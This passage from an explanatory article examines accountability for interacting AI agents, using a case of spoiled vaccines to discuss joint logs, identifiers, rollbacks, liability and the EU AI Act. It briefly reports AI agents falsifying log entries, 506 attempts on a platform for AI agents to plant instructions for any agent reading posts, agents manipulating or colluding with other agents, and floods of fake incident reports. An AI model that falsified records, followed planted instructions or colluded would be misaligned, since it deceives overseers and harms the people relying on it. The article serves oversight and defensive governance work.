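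Each firm's log shows two harmless hours. An investigator can find the cause only by combining the logs, which the firms must prepare for in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a scheme in which each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions. A shared identity system links every entry to an agent and its principal, and a shared log makes later changes detectable. The investigator can then pick out the entries for this shipment, put them in chronological order and add up the hours.

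A signature shows that a firm stands by its record, but not that the record is true. If the haulier's log puts the handover at ten and the warehouse's log puts it at eleven, both signatures may be valid. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as readings from a temperature sensor. Agents can also falsify entries, as some did during the Hugging Face incident.

A list of events is not enough to find the source of a bad instruction, so the organisations can also tag each piece of text with its origin when it enters the system and keep the tag attached as agents pass the text along. This would help with attacks like those on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for any agent that read the posts.

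Nobody will look for the agent or organisation responsible until they know that something has gone wrong. The firm that runs an agent may never see how its messages affect another firm's agents, so Chan and colleagues propose letting agents and people report incidents involving agents they have dealt with. Such a system would need to filter out fake reports, which agents could write in large numbers. Firms are also reluctant to publish their own failures. The Australian report lists this as an open problem, because public databases mostly record dramatic accidents and miss the subtler ones that companies find and fix internally. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, might persuade more firms to share their failures.

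### Reversing what agents did

Banks can cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues would extend such "rollbacks" to more of the actions agents take. For example, two people could let their agents trade on the condition that a neutral monitor cancels the deal if it finds that one agent manipulated the other.

In an example from the Australian report, an agent negotiates to buy computer hardware for its principal. The principal sets a spending limit of $20,000, realises a few days into the negotiation that it should have been $10,000, and corrects it. But the agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. The principal can cancel if there is a cooling-off period, and otherwise has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking the limit again just before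 agreeing to the deal.

Easy reversals can make people careless. Suppose one order in 100 is a mistake that costs $1,000 to undo, and a buyer can prevent such mistakes with checks that cost $5 per order. The checks are worthwhile, because without them mistakes cost an average of $10 per order. But if the seller pays for every reversal, the buyer saves $5 per order by not checking. If the buyer pays the first $600 of each reversal, skipping the checks costs it an average of $6 per order, so checking is cheaper. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with this kind of excess.

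No rollback can restore the clinic's vaccines, so people have to prevent that kind of harm or compensate the victim.

### Reasons not to take part

An identifier that tracks an agent across services also tracks its user. Even if the identifier doesn't contain a name, the times and details of the agent's activities can reveal who is using it. Someone could steal the database that links identifiers to accounts, or a government could demand it. Attackers could also use identifiers to pick out agents worth manipulating. Less anonymity might deter whistleblowers as well as fraudsters.

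People can avoid identification by running an agent on their own computer, where no deployer issues a record, or by using someone else's identifier. They can also hide the link between two agents by manually copying the first agent's inputs into a new session.

A missing identifier is a reason for suspicion but far from proof of bad intent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and that 90% of the honest agents carry identifiers but only 20% of the malicious ones do. Then 80 malicious agents and 990 honest ones lack identifiers, so about 7% of the agents without identifiers are malicious, compared with 0.2% of those with them. A service that blocked every agent without an identifier would block 80% of the malicious agents, but over 90% of the agents it blocked would be honest.

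Chan and colleagues recommend a milder approach. Services could limit how fast unidentified agents can send requests but still let them in, and governments could require identifiers only for high-stakes actions, such as large payments. The proposal's best precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection. It became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that didn't use it.

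Identifiers are also of little use until others recognise them, so a firm gains little by adopting them first. The Australian report warns that large suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google could adopt incompatible standards, and it found no obvious institution to make their identity systems work together. It also lists as an open problem the lack of a shared testing ground where rival organisations can see how their agents interact. In the open environment, no central body has the authority to require identifiers.

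The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo with the Brookings Institution lists five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight or collude.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they spread.
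- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The first four would be hard to put into practice without the fifth. A haulier has little reason to pay for joint logs that may later show it was to blame, unless an insurer or a large customer requires them.

### Who pays for the vaccines

Laws differ between countries, but most claims for accidental harm rest on one of two principles. Under fault-based liability, a firm pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm that its activity caused, however careful it was.

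Suppose the vaccines were worth $90,000 and the clinic had no contract with either firm. Under a fault-based rule, the haulier and the warehouse can each argue that two warm hours are harmless and that its agent followed instructions. Following instructions isn't a complete defence, because the instructions may have been careless. The court would ask what the firms could have foreseen and what it would have cost to prevent the loss.

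If the two delays coincide in one shipment out of 500, the expected loss is $90,000/500, or $180 per shipment. Suppose either firm could prevent the loss by paying someone $120 per shipment to check a temperature sensor. A firm that could have foreseen the danger and didn't pay for the check was arguably careless. But if neither firm had reason to expect the other's delay, neither was at fault, and the clinic bears the whole loss.

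Under strict liability, the clinic has to prove only that each firm's delay was a cause, not that either firm was careless. It can easily show this from the joint log, because the vaccines would have survived if either agent had kept them cold. A court might then make each firm pay $45,000. Some legal systems let the victim claim the full sum from either firm, which can then recover a share from the other. This protects the clinic if nobody can trace the warehouse's agent. If each firm owed only its own half, the clinic would then get $45,000 from the haulier and lose the rest.

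The choice between fault-based and strict liability matters more as agents become harder to understand. Fault depends on what people could have foreseen, so the less predictable agents' interactions are, the more often a fault-based rule will leave victims to bear their own losses. Strict liability compensates victims even if nobody could have foreseen the accident, provided the firms or their insurers can afford to pay. It also gives firms a reason to look for unnoticed dangers.

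Under either rule, splitting the loss weakens the incentive to prevent the next accident. A firm that expects to pay half of every loss saves $90 per shipment by preventing it, which isn't enough to justify spending $120 on the check. The two firms could pay $60 each for the check, but only if they know that their agents' delays add up.

Some harmful behaviour may not break any law. Campedelli distinguishes criminal and otherwise unlawful machine behaviour from behaviour that is merely deviant, such as two agents distorting prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal.

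### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' outputs. Most of its duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or justice. The haulier's and the warehouse's agents might well meet neither condition. In June 2026 the EU's governments approved a postponement, so the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

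*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act is poorly suited to agents even where it applies. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. It divides duties among the maker of a model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. The vaccine accident could involve six such companies, three for each agent, and each could correctly document its own part without anyone noticing that the two delays add up to more than three hours.

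The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. As Chan and colleagues observe, people may still not know which system it is, so the rule cannot replace an identifier.

In the United States, companies are writing some of the technical standards for agents. Google's A2A protocol sets out how agents from different organisations can exchange messages, and Google has recruited large firms to support it. NIST, the government's standards agency, has a general framework for managing AI risks, which advises organisations to decide which risks to deal with first. Such standards could make it easier to trace what happened to the vaccines, but they don't determine who has to pay for them.

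### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

The five risks that the experts considered most severe included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers, but not multi-agent risks. Still, the experts' average estimate for each of the 24 risks was at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe enough market crash would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues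 warn against reading these averages of personal judgements as measured frequencies.

For most of the risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. That division makes sense for dangers that a developer can remove from a model before anyone uses it. It fits the clinic's case less well, because the danger came from two limits that the haulier and the warehouse had each set for themselves, and the developers of their models could not see both.
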